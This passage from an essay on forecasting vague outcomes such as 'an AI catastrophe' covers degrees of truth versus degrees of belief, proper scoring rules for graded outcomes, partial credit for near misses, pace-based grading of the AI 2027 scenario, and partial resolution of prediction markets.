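The last row follows the rules that Schiffer uses in his own examples, which multiply ordinary beliefs and take the minimum or maximum of vagueness-related ones. Its entries add up to 0.97 instead of 1, apparently because the rules combine averages. If we instead apply the minimum rule to each possible pair of hair count and height, and then average the results, the vagueness-related entries become 0.31 and 0.19 and the row adds up to 1. This seems to fix the error, but it uses Smith's method.

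Schiffer would not accept the repair, because he rejects degrees of truth. He argues that if "Harry is bald" were only half true, calling it true would be plainly wrong, and nobody should be tempted to do so. MacFarlane answers that "true" can come in degrees as well. If "Harry is bald" is true to degree 1/2, so are "It is true that Harry is bald" and "It is false that Harry is bald". Neither is plainly wrong, which explains why we are tempted to say both.

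### One belief with two sources

Smith gets both results for the coins without a second kind of belief. He applies the rule for "and" to degrees of truth within each possible outcome, then averages the results. When a coin lands, "heads" is completely true or completely false, so the minimum and product rules agree in all four outcomes and the average is 1/4. The shiny coin and the old coin involve only one outcome, in which the minimum rule gives 1/2. The product rule would give 1/4 there too, leaving no difference to explain. People should therefore not apply the minimum rule to chances, but the coin example doesn't establish that there are two kinds of belief.

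Smith's positive argument is that a person does only one thing at a time, so their tendency to act can have only one strength. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that one action doesn't imply one tendency behind it. In her example, if Smith is right, someone who wants coffee should reach more readily for a drink the closer it is to being coffee. But they may have no inclination to drink a mixture on the border between coffee and tea, or may accept only mixtures very close to coffee. We could say they want something that is *definitely* coffee, but that won't fit someone whose interest falls off less regularly.

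Smith gives the example of a basketball coach who wants tall players, "the taller the better". Keefe points out that the coach then picks one player over another because he believes the first is taller. His degree of belief that either player is tall doesn't affect the choice. Likewise, a health minister who wants as few deaths as possible compares death tolls, and whether a toll counts as a catastrophe doesn't affect her choice.

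Keefe's main objection is that Smith's formula rules out some differences in degree of belief. Bob and Cam both know exactly how tall Tek is, and Tek is a borderline case of "tall". Bob is slightly more willing than Cam to call him tall, so it seems natural to say that Bob has a higher degree of belief that Tek is tall. But because neither man is uncertain about anything, the formula gives both the same degree of belief, which is the degree to which Tek is actually tall. It would likewise give 1/3 for both forecasters who accept every finding about the accident with 100 deaths but disagree about whether to call it a catastrophe.

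Keefe accepts that standard probability theory also relies on objective truth values, since it counts each possible outcome as making a statement true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. But Keefe says that people's own judgements still enter through the probabilities they give to the outcomes. Smith's formula leaves no room for the person's own judgement when there is only one possible outcome and the statement is vague. Smith could bring it back by using the degree of truth that Bob *thinks* the statement has. That seems a reasonable amendment, but we could then no longer work out anybody's degree of belief from Smith's theory of truth.

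She also doubts that we could measure such degrees. The usual method is to ask what odds a person would accept, but Smith himself says it is irrational to place an ordinary bet on a vague statement, because nobody could decide who had won. Smith and Milne propose bets that pay out in part, which avoid that problem in theory, but Keefe calls them unworkable because nobody could agree on the outcome. Asking people to choose between things is no easier, because someone picking between a borderline red ball and a borderline big rabbit may just pick arbitrarily.

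These objections are strong against a theory of what goes on in people's minds, but much weaker against a forecasting site. Bob and Cam can disagree about the word "catastrophe" and still both state 1/3 for the leak, because the site has asked them what value its published scale will give. The scale also settles the bets that Keefe thinks nobody could settle.

Another of her objections does apply to the site. She argues that the expected degree, even if we treat it only as a useful summary, can't guide action without its components. A forecaster with a credence of 1/3 that the tank will burst can sensibly bet on it at the right odds, but by Smith's own advice she should not place an ordinary bet on the leak, even though its number is also 1/3. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* similarly concludes that we should not merge the kinds of belief into one function.

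This last objection would hold even if Smith's theory of belief were correct, because any average loses information. An expected toll of 100 deaths can mean 100 certain deaths or a 1% chance of 10,000, and neither case involves a vague word. The remedy is to report more than the average, whichever theory of belief is right.

Keefe doubts that a single theory covers people's attitudes to borderline cases. If Tek is borderline tall, people sometimes say they don't know whether Tek is tall, sometimes that Tek neither is nor isn't, and sometimes that Tek is "tall-ish". Only some of these attitudes have anything like an exact degree. If Keefe is right, a site that asks users how strongly they believe that 100 deaths are a catastrophe may collect numbers that don't measure anything definite. That possibility is another reason to fix the scale in advance.

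### Uncertainty about the degree itself

A person can also be uncertain how true a vague statement is. *Fuzzy Epistemicism* (MacFarlane, 2010) proposes a theory that allows for this. The theory combines degrees of truth with hidden boundaries, according to *Cuts and Clouds*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the collection containing the paper.

Critics often say that combining degrees of truth with hidden boundaries is pointless, because anyone who accepts hidden boundaries might as well accept a single one between true and false and drop the degrees. MacFarlane answers with Schiffer's observation about mixed feelings. If true and false were the only options, being torn over a borderline case would have to be ordinary uncertainty about which side of the line it is on, and MacFarlane thinks it isn't.

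On this theory, someone who knows that 100 people died can still be unsure which scale for "catastrophe" is correct. If she gives equal credence to the two logarithmic scales in the earlier comparison, on which 100 deaths have degrees of 0.33 and 0.07, her expected degree of truth is 0.20. Her attitude is then partly uncertainty and partly ambivalence. The theory can also describe Bob and Cam as giving different credences to different scales, but it then implies that one of them could be mistaken.

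MacFarlane has since argued against hidden boundaries of every kind. His 2019 paper starts from the idea that a speaker intends her listeners to recognise what she is telling them. Someone who calls an apple large hardly ever has an exact cut-off in mind, so she can't intend anyone to recognise it. Degrees make this problem worse, because there are many more possible scales than cut-offs and people would find it even harder to settle on the same one. He now thinks speakers share only rough limits on how they plan to use a word, and that there is nothing to discover inside those limits.

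His later argument seems right about ordinary conversation, but a forecasting site is unusual. Its users can all follow the same exact scale if the site publishes one. When the site's operators have chosen a scale but not published it, the boundaries exist but are hidden from users.

### Separating the two in a forecast

A reader who sees "33% chance of an AI catastrophe" usually can't tell whether the number expresses a degree of truth or a degree of belief. The forecaster's written reasons may help. "Could count as", "arguably" and "depending on what you mean" suggest that she has included some judgement about whether the word "catastrophe" applies, while "might happen" and "we don't know yet" suggest uncertainty about events. Many forecasts contain both, as in "accidents are becoming more common, and even a small one would arguably qualify".

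A more reliable test is to ask her what she would say if she knew the exact death toll. If she would still give 30% or 60% for some tolls, she is either grading the event or guessing how a judge would rule, and a further question can establish which. Another check is to ask for the chances of reaching several exact tolls. Suppose she gives 60% to at least 100 deaths, 5% to at least 1,000 and 25% to "a catastrophe". The last figure lies between the other two, so she may be counting some of the smaller events in part, but she may instead have an exact cut-off of about 300 deaths in mind.

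It is also a warning sign if a forecast barely changes when important facts come in. Suppose that on the evening of the accident, rescuers can't yet reach part of the plant, and the forecaster reports the following:

| Deaths | Her credence | Degree of "catastrophe" | Credence × degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50% | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 2/3 | 0.20 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.37** |

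By morning the rescuers have finished, and the toll is 100. Her total falls only from 0.37 to 0.33, even though she is now certain of the toll and the expected number of deaths has dropped from 352 to 100. The second column shows how much she has learned, because its entries change to 0%, 100% and 0%.

A forecast in this form also lets people dispute the credences and the degrees separately. An engineer who thinks 1,000 deaths less likely can change only the credences. Someone who prefers the logarithmic scale from 50 to 1,000,000 deaths can apply it to the original credences and will get a total of 0.13 in the evening and 0.07 in the morning.

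The site has to ask for the two columns separately, because nobody can reliably recover them from the total. MacFarlane's 2019 paper shows why with plain assertions. Suppose readers think the toll is either 100 or 1,000, and that a newspaper's cut-off for "catastrophe" is either 50 deaths or 500. If the newspaper then calls the accident a catastrophe, readers can rule out a toll of 100 combined with a cut-off of 500, but either toll and either cut-off is still possible. Readers have the same problem when a probability is attached to the word. A market that pays out its last price makes the problem worse, because it turns traders' confidence into the official answer, as the later section on settlement discusses.

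For most decisions, only the credences about death tolls matter. *Vagueness and Decision*, a chapter on how to act when some of one's beliefs are vague, describes a view on which rational action depends entirely on a person's attitudes to precise statements. The decisions about hospital beds and evacuating the city both fit this view, because people can make them without knowing how well "catastrophe" describes the result.

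Whether the word "catastrophe" applies matters when money or a legal duty depends on it. Suppose an insurance policy covers losses from "an AI catastrophe" without defining the term, and 100 people die. The insurer needs to know how likely a court is to apply the word. A degree of truth of 1/3 doesn't provide that probability, because judges might still almost always rule that 100 deaths are enough. In such cases, the report should have a separate column, labeled as a credence, for the chance that a court would apply the word at each death toll.

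## Choosing the question format and scoring the forecast

A forecasting site can ask one graded question about a catastrophe and resolve it partway between no and yes, ask several threshold questions that each resolve to yes or no, or ask for a probability distribution over the death toll. The table shows what the forecaster in the invented case would enter in each of these three formats, and how each would resolve if 100 people died.

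| Format | What she enters | Resolution after 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| One graded question | 10.3% | 1/3 |
| Three threshold questions | 20% for at least 100 deaths, 8% for at least 1,000, 3% for at least 10,000 | Yes, no, no |
| Full distribution | 80% for no event, 12% for 100 deaths, 5% for 1,000, 3% for 10,000 | 100 deaths |

### A degree as an average of thresholds

Her 10.3% is the average of her three threshold forecasts because any scale that only rises with the death toll is a weighted set of thresholds.

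To see why, think of the scale as a staircase. Each step stands at some exact death toll t and has a height w, and the heights add up to 1. An event climbs every step whose toll it reaches, and its degree is the total height it has climbed. If [D ≥ t] stands for 1 when the death toll D is at least t and for 0 otherwise, the degree is

μ(D) = w₁[D ≥ t₁] + w₂[D ≥ t₂] + …

The average value of [D ≥ t] is simply the probability that D is at least t. Averages of sums are sums of averages, even when the parts depend on each other as heavily as these do, so

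expected degree = w₁P(D ≥ t₁) + w₂P(D ≥ t₂) + …

A smooth scale has infinitely many tiny steps, so the sum becomes an integral. The invented scale rises evenly with the logarithm of deaths, so a third of its height lies between 10 and 100 deaths, a third between 100 and 1,000, and a third between 1,000 and 10,000. The forecaster gives 20% to every threshold in the first stretch, because the smallest event she considers possible has 100 deaths. She gives 8% to every threshold in the second stretch and 3% to every threshold in the third. The weighted average is therefore (20% + 8% + 3%)/3 = 10.3%.

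The same arithmetic explains why her forecast changed so much between scales in the earlier comparison, since each scale weights the same three probabilities differently.

| Scale | Weight on 20% | Weight on 8% | Weight on 3% | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, 10 to 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 10.3% |
| The imagined respondent | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 9.6% |
| Straight line in deaths, 10 to 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 3.6% |

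The scale must never fall. "Moderate accident" may fit 100 deaths better than either 1 or 10,000, so its scale would rise and then fall, and the falling part would need steps with negative heights. The formula would still give the right expected degree, but it would no longer be an average.

Three thresholds are also too few for some forecasters. An event with 300 deaths has degree 0.49 on the invented scale, but it passes only one of the three thresholds and so gets 0.33. Moving the thresholds to the middle of each stretch, at about 32, 316 and 3,162 deaths, limits this error to 1/6 in either direction. With ten thresholds placed the same way, the error is at most 1/20.

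A supervaluationist can accept all of this without believing in degrees of truth. On that theory, the weights are the shares of the admissible sharpenings of "catastrophe" that lie in each stretch, and 10.3% is the share on which the forecaster should expect "AI will cause a catastrophe" to be true. An epistemicist can also use the number, by treating the weights as credences about where the word's hidden boundary lies. For her, 10.3% is then the ordinary probability of a catastrophe, provided that her beliefs about the word are independent of her beliefs about accidents.

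People with three incompatible theories of vagueness can therefore all enter the same forecast, so a site can run a graded question without asking its users to believe that anything is partly true. This agreement holds only for questions with a single clause, because shares of sharpenings combine as Edgington's verities do and not by the minimum rule. It also requires everyone to use the same weights, which none of the theories provides.

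### What one number leaves out

In the earlier examples, very different beliefs about death tolls produced the same 10.3%, so nobody can recover those beliefs from that number or convert it to another scale. If the forecaster is badly wrong, nobody can tell from the number whether she misjudged how often accidents happen or how deadly they are.

Threshold questions keep this information at only a few points. They don't distinguish between outcomes that fall between two thresholds or above the highest, so a site that covers very large disasters should add a threshold at a million deaths or more. They also bring back the sudden jump that a graded scale removes. Suppose two official counts put a death toll at 995 and 1,005. Choosing between them flips the answer to one of the three questions, so the share of thresholds passed changes by a third. On the graded scale, the choice changes the degree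 by about 0.0014.

Forecasters' time is also limited, which is probably the best reason to ask a single graded question. A site with patient forecasters would do better to collect the thresholds or the distribution and calculate the graded number from those.

### Scoring an outcome of one-third

A forecasting site needs a score that people can maximize only by reporting what they believe. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, state the condition for a yes-or-no question. A scoring rule gives one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, and both depend on the probability the forecaster states. The rule is strictly proper if her expected score is highest only when she states the probability she believes. Matheson and Winkler name three common strictly proper rules: quadratic (squared error), logarithmic and spherical.

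All three stay proper when the outcome can lie between 0 and 1, provided that "what she believes" now means her expected outcome. Let p be the stated forecast, y the resolution and m the average value of y according to her own credences. For squared error, where lower is better, write p − y as (p − m) + (m − y) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because y is on average equal to m. That leaves

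expected (p − y)² = (p − m)² + variance of y

Her forecast doesn't affect the variance of y, and the first term is smallest, at zero, when p = m. In the invented case, m is 0.103 and the variance is about 0.055, so she expects a score of 0.055 if she states 10.3%. She would expect 0.064 if she stated 20%, the chance of at least 100 deaths, and 0.060 if she stated 3%, the chance of a complete catastrophe.

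The logarithmic score normally pays ln p if the answer is yes and ln(1 − p) if it is no, and higher is better. For a partial outcome, the natural extension is to pay y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Since y appears only as a multiplier, the expected score is

m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p)

The slope of the expected score is m/p − (1 − m)/(1 − p). This is positive when p is below m and negative when p is above m, so the expected score is highest at p = m.

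The second derivation works for any proper rule, including the spherical rule. If a rule gives a score of S₁(p) for yes and S₂(p) for no, a site can score a graded outcome with the mixture yS₁(p) + (1 − y)S₂(p). The forecaster then expects mS₁(p) + (1 − m)S₂(p), the same score she would expect from a yes-or-no question with probability m. Since the rule is proper for the yes-or-no question, it is also proper for the graded one.

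Some reasonable-looking scores reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the site scored people by how many percentage points their forecasts were off. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of no event, so stating 0% would give her an expected error of 10.3 points, compared with 16.5 for her honest forecast of 10.3%. Such a score pushes everyone's forecasts towards zero for any rare disaster.

Partial outcomes also make the logarithmic score harsher on forecasts of 0% and 100%. A forecast of 0% on a yes-or-no question receives an infinite penalty only if the answer is yes. If the question is graded, an accident with 11 deaths resolves to 0.014, which gives an infinite penalty to everyone who forecast either 0% or 100%.

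### Two versions of the squared error

Squared error can score a partial outcome in two ways, and a site has to say which it uses. The site can square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, or it can average the scores for yes and no, weighted by the outcome. If someone forecasts 10% and the question resolves to 1/3, the first method gives a score of about 0.054 and the second about 0.277.

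| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the outcome | (0.10 − 0.33)² | 0.054 |
| Mixture of yes and no | 1/3 × (0.10 − 1)² + 2/3 × (0.10 − 0)² | 0.277 |

The second score is five times the first, though the forecast and the outcome are the same. Multiplying out the mixture shows where the difference comes from:

y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² = (p − y)² + y(1 − y)

The gap is y(1 − y), or 0.222 when y is 1/3. It doesn't contain p, so it is the same for everyone who answered the question. Forecasters therefore have no reason to change their forecasts, and their ranking on that question stays the same. A second person who forecast 20% would beat the first by 0.037 under both methods.

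Comparing scores under the mixture can mislead when people have answered different questions. Suppose Ann forecasts 1/3 on a question that resolves to 1/3, and Ben forecasts 40% on another question that resolves to no. Under the mixture, Ann scores 0.222 and Ben scores 0.160. Ben's lower score makes him look like the better forecaster, although Ann could not have done better. Scoring by the squared distance to the outcome gives Ann 0 and Ben 0.160.

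The distance version also distorts scores. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on every question that resolves to yes or no, but 0 on one that resolves to 1/2. A person whose questions often resolve partway will therefore tend to get better scores than someone equally skilled whose questions don't. Under either method, the safest remedy is to remove this gap by comparing people only with others who answered the same question, for example by subtracting the average forecaster's score.

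The logarithmic score has a similar gap. When a question resolves to 1/3, a forecast of 1/3 still gets a penalty of 0.64, and a forecast of 10% gets 0.84. Only the difference of 0.20 reflects a mistake. A site can subtract the unavoidable 0.64 because it also depends on y alone.

A site whose software accepts only yes or no can create the same incentives with a lottery. If an accident kills 100 people, the judge rolls a die and resolves the question to yes on a one or a two and to no otherwise. A forecast of 10% then scores 0.81 a third of the time and 0.01 the rest, which averages 0.277, the same as the mixture. The lottery is equivalent to picking one sharpening at random, since a third of the admissible cut-offs are at or below 100 deaths. But it adds luck to the scores, so two people with identical forecasts on two similar accidents could score 0.81 and 0.01.

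### Scoring a whole distribution

Some scores for a full distribution depend only on how much probability the forecaster gave to the exact value that occurred. Matheson and Winkler thought such rules deficient because they don't account for how much probability lies nearby. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of no event and a 50% chance of 1,000 deaths, while another gives a 50% chance of no event and a 50% chance of 100 deaths. If 10,000 people die, both forecasters get the same score because neither gave that toll any probability, even though the first came closer.

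Matheson and Winkler built a better rule out of yes-or-no scores. They imagined an experimenter who picks a cut-off, asks whether the quantity falls above or below it, and scores the forecaster's probability for that one question with any proper rule. A forecaster who doesn't know the cut-off should be honest about all of them. Her payoff would depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, however, so the experimenter instead pays the average of the scores over all possible cut-offs. With squared error, the average is

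w₁(P(D ≥ t₁) − [D ≥ t₁])² + w₂(P(D ≥ t₂) − [D ≥ t₂])² + …

With a handful of equally weighted cut-offs, this is equivalent to what meteorologists already called the ranked probability score. With a continuous range of cut-offs, it is now called the continuous ranked probability score. For the forecaster in the invented case, with 100 deaths and three cut-offs, it works out as follows:

| Threshold | Her probability | Outcome | Squared error |
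|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 deaths | 20% | 1 | 0.640 |
| At least 1,000 deaths | 8% | 0 | 0.006 |
| At least 10,000 deaths | 3% | 0 | 0.001 |
| Average | 10.3% | 1/3 | 0.216 |

Lower is better on this score. Both forecasters missed the toll of 10,000, but the one who allowed for 1,000 deaths gets 0.50 and the one who allowed for only 100 gets 0.75.

The last row of the table also shows how this score differs from the score on a graded question. The graded question compares only the two averages, 10.3% and 1/3, and gives a squared error of 0.053. The ranked probability score squares each error before averaging, so mistakes in opposite directions can't cancel. The engineers in the earlier example saw a one-in-three chance that a tank would burst and kill 10,000 people, with no deaths otherwise. If the tank leaks instead and kills exactly 100, the question resolves to 1/3, which matches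 their graded forecast, so they get a perfect score for an outcome they considered impossible. The ranked probability score gives them 0.222, slightly worse than the forecaster's 0.216. The graded score is still proper, because before the event nobody could have expected to gain by misreporting, but it is a poor guide to who understood the danger.

The site chooses the weights. Matheson and Winkler suggest putting more weight where the experimenter most wants careful answers. If the site uses the steps of its published scale as the weights, the score and the graded question will emphasize the same parts of the range. Counting every death equally works less well, because a single huge disaster would outweigh the rest of the forecaster's record. With one cut-off for each death up to 10,000, her squared errors add up to 78 if 100 people die and to about 9,300 if 10,000 die. With the logarithmic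 weights, the two scores are 0.216 and 0.809.

They also note that averaging the score over all cut-offs is mathematically the same as drawing one cut-off at random and using its score, but they prefer to use the average. The random draw is another form of the lottery in the last section, and the reason to avoid it is the same.

Metaculus offers questions with a numerical answer. When the site introduced them, Metaculus' *Me-calculus* explained that a user draws a probability distribution over a range of values and earns more points for putting more probability on the number that occurs. The total probability is fixed, so a narrow curve scores well if it is in the right place and badly if it isn't. Described this way, the points depend on the probability at the realised value, the feature that Matheson and Winkler criticised. Their criticism matters less for smooth, broad curves, where a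 high probability at one value usually comes with a high probability nearby.

Death tolls from AI don't suit a smooth curve very well. The forecaster in the invented case puts 80% on exactly zero, and a logarithmic axis can't show zero. A site could first have forecasters estimate the probability of any event with more than 10 deaths, and then give a distribution of the toll if one happens. They would also need a way to enter the probability of a toll above the top of the range, since such tolls may account for most of the expected deaths.

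### Credit for being almost right

So far, y has depended only on what happened. Forecasters who turn out to be wrong often ask for a different kind of partial credit, arguing that the event nearly happened.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 of their forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts barely beat someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance. Experts who drew on many ideas ("foxes") did better than those who applied one big idea to everything ("hedgehogs").

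When their forecasts failed, some experts said the outcome they predicted had "almost come to pass" or hadn't happened *yet*. Others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock changed the scoring to take these excuses into account. His fuzzy-set adjustments gave experts partial credit for being almost right, which in effect moves the recorded outcome part of the way towards the forecast. The hedgehogs stood to gain most, but Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that none of the changes closed their gap with the foxes.

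An example shows how generous the scoring must be to reverse a ranking. Suppose one expert gives a war a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and no war happens.

| Recorded outcome | Score of the 90% forecast | Score of the 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no credit) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster ties with the other only if the recorded outcome is 0.5, halfway between the two forecasts. To record that outcome, a judge would have to count a war that never happened as half a war. Smaller amounts of credit greatly reduce the bold forecaster's penalty, but the other forecast still scores better.

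The table applies the same outcome to both experts, which people asking for credit seldom do. Collins notes that the experts commonly said their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but almost none of them excused others who had predicted an event that didn't occur. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, had already found that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their view of the past, but readily said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true. Both tendencies were strongest among people with a high need for closure and simplicity. A site that lets each forecaster argue for their own value of y will mostly measure how well they argue.

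A deeper problem, which Machina warned about, is that a near miss isn't a partial truth. If a tank beside a city almost bursts and nobody dies, "AI caused a catastrophe" is false. The near miss may be good evidence that the chance of a disaster had been high, and so that a forecast of 30% was more sensible than one of 1%. That is a reason to think better of the forecaster's judgement, but not to record that a disaster partly happened. If she is right about such risks in general, her scores over many forecasts will reflect it anyway.

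Some near misses involve a measured amount, such as growth of 3.2% when someone predicted more than 3.25%. For these, a site can ask about many thresholds and score the answers with the ranked probability score, which gives credit for closeness by a rule known beforehand.

Conditional forecasts give people even more room for excuses. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe a forecaster who predicts what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. The government adopts something close to it, the predicted result doesn't follow, and the forecaster says the condition was never met, as experts in Tetlock's study did.

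A published scale for the condition would remove most of this room. The site can grade the degree c to which the condition was met and score the forecast as c(p − y)². If the condition is met to degree 0.8, the forecast gets 80% weight, and the forecaster can't withdraw it. The best forecast under this score is the expected value of c × y divided by the expected value of c. For "If people lose control of an AI system, will AI cause a catastrophe?", that is 44%, the same as Milne's bets gave.

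Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that "being right or wrong is a matter of degree." He was talking about the probability scale, where someone who gave 70% to an event that happened did better than someone who gave 60%. The forecast probability p comes in degrees even when the outcome y is always 0 or 1.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The excuse that something "hasn't come about yet" can be turned into a measurement. The research group AI Futures Project has tried this with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives during 2027. The scenario contains many dated figures, most of which were bound to be at least slightly off, so marking each one right or wrong would have discarded most of what readers could learn from them.

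AI Futures Project first graded its AI 2027 scenario in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each figure a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was well behind. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

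The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 58% of the scenario's pace, a development predicted to take two years would take 41 months, and at 84% it would take 29. The group preferred the lower figures because it didn't think computing power deserved nearly half the weight. That reason is fair, and the choice didn't favor a higher score, but the group made it after seeing the results. A forecaster who wants this kind of grade should publish the weights along with the predictions.

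The score also depends on the starting point. One of the worst results was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the companies' own research. After the scenario came out, a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that early-2025 tools had slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start, so measured against the original figures there had been almost no progress. It told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

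The estimate was higher by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% and used 75% as a working figure. Part of what changed was the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and left out a prediction about Chinese computing power for lack of data. The biggest miss was public attention to AI, as measured by a survey. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before. A commenter objected that the survey was more trustworthy than their impressions, which came from people who follow AI news. Kokotajlo partly agreed, but thought public attention perhaps shouldn't have counted towards the pace at all, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people notice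 it.

Measuring pace cannot score predictions about what kind of thing would happen. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by the middle of 2026, and the August update called that part "more of a miss". A scorer could call the merger late, but if it never happens, there will be no pace to report. The method is meant for a world that roughly follows the predicted path at a different speed, so the scorer first has to judge whether it does.

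A pace is an estimate of how late things are running, not a degree of truth. "The best score will be 85% by mid-2025" was false in mid-2025, however fast scores were rising. The group uses the pace to adjust its forecasts of what comes next, which seems to be its best use. Judging past forecasts by their pace can be too lenient. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18. But something that takes 18 months instead of six has a pace of 33%. Todd's comparison with other forecasters still stands, since most of them erred further in the opposite direction.

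Others count a partial success as half a success. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 59 of its own predictions and found 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. Its success rate is 53% if only full hits count and 59% with partial credit, which matches half a point for each partial hit. Giving both figures shows how much the partial credit matters. Neither is a proper score, though, since forecasters can raise their count of hits by predicting things that are nearly certain.

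In November 2026, *AI 2027*'s measure of how much AI speeds up progress went from behind schedule to ahead of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the measure five months ahead of the scenario. They did not regrade the other predictions, so the 70% to 90% from August remains the latest overall figure.

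The same update contains a forecast that a proper score can handle, because it gives a probability for an exact threshold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, the forecast's squared error is at least 0.92 out of a possible 1, whatever weights or starting point are chosen.

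## Settling a question partway

By the time a judge settles a question, the forecasters have already made their forecasts, and on a prediction market they have money on the answer. A good score can still reward honest forecasts when the result is a fraction, but somebody has to decide the fraction. Forecasting sites have tried several ways of doing this, and in most of them the fraction measures something other than a degree of truth.

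### What a judge can do

The strictest judge follows the written criteria exactly. This prevents favouritism but can miss the point of the question. A forecasting tournament once asked whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea, and defined that as a fatal clash. The organisers wanted to know about Chinese military aggression, but the question was settled when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

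A question writer can specify what happens if a data source closes or starts publishing a range, but no writer can foresee every case, so the rules also need a simple fallback. One COVID-19 question asked how many cases Johns Hopkins University would have "reported/estimated" by a certain date. Because testing was so limited, the reported and estimated totals were likely to be far apart, and forecasters spent part of their effort guessing which total the judges would use.

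Annulling the question avoids an unfair result, but the forecasters get no feedback. The prediction market Augur let people bet on "invalid" as a separate outcome, so traders who expected a question to be ruled invalid could at least profit from it.

The judge can also resolve a market to a number. Suppose rain ends a baseball game in the seventh inning, and betting closed before the first pitch. If the score is tied, the judge can resolve the market at 50%. If the home team is three runs ahead, the judge can use the percentage of teams with that lead at that stage that have gone on to win. This is a better guide than the last market price, which traders set before they had seen any of the game. But it estimates how likely the home team was to win if play had continued, so a figure of 90% doesn't make "the home team won" 90% true.

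Outside experts can help settle a hard case. The organisers of one contest on Metaculus promised to consult at least three people who knew neither the contestants' identities nor the organisers' hypotheses. A site can go further and ask forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will decide, which allows questions about things nobody can yet define. But experts cost money and still need some way to decide, and forecasters have to study the experts as well as the events themselves.

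A contract on a growing count could instead pay in instalments. On the invented scale, sellers would pay buyers a third of the stake once officials confirmed at least 100 deaths, and another third if the confirmed toll reached 1,000. This gives forecasters some early feedback, but large early payments are rare because the range of possible tolls usually stays wide until shortly before the question closes. The confirmed minimum may also never reach the true toll, so traders learn to forecast the minimum instead.

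The size of that last error depends on the scale. If 1,000 people died but officials can confirm only 700, a contract that pays per death pays 30% too little. On the logarithmic scale, the payout is 0.615 instead of 0.667. Paying in instalments doesn't help with a vague word that has no scale, because no evidence about the deaths would put a lower bound on the degree to which the event was a "catastrophe".

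### Percentages on Manifold

Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, lets a market's creator settle it at any percentage. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* explains the payouts. A YES share normally pays 1 if the answer is yes, and a NO share pays 1 if it is no. If the creator resolves the market to 30%, 100 YES shares pay 30 and 100 NO shares pay 70. One share of each still pays 1 in total, so the site neither gains nor loses.

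A partial resolution pays each share a fraction of its full value, which is different from splitting the winnings equally or refunding everyone. Suppose the invented question is a market, and YES is trading at 0.10 when the accident with 100 deaths happens and the question resolves at 0.33. Someone who bought 100 YES shares at that price paid 10 and receives 33, a gain of 23. Someone who bought 100 NO shares paid 90 and receives 67, a loss of 23. The YES buyer profits even though the event was closer to "not a catastrophe" than to a catastrophe. That is fair, because the price had implied an expected resolution well below a third.

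In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, Daniel Reeves argues for verdicts such as "this counts as 75% YES", mostly by criticizing annulment. Annulling a market undoes every trade, so people who predicted a price movement and sold at a profit lose that profit. Traders who expect annulment also have less reason to work on their forecasts.

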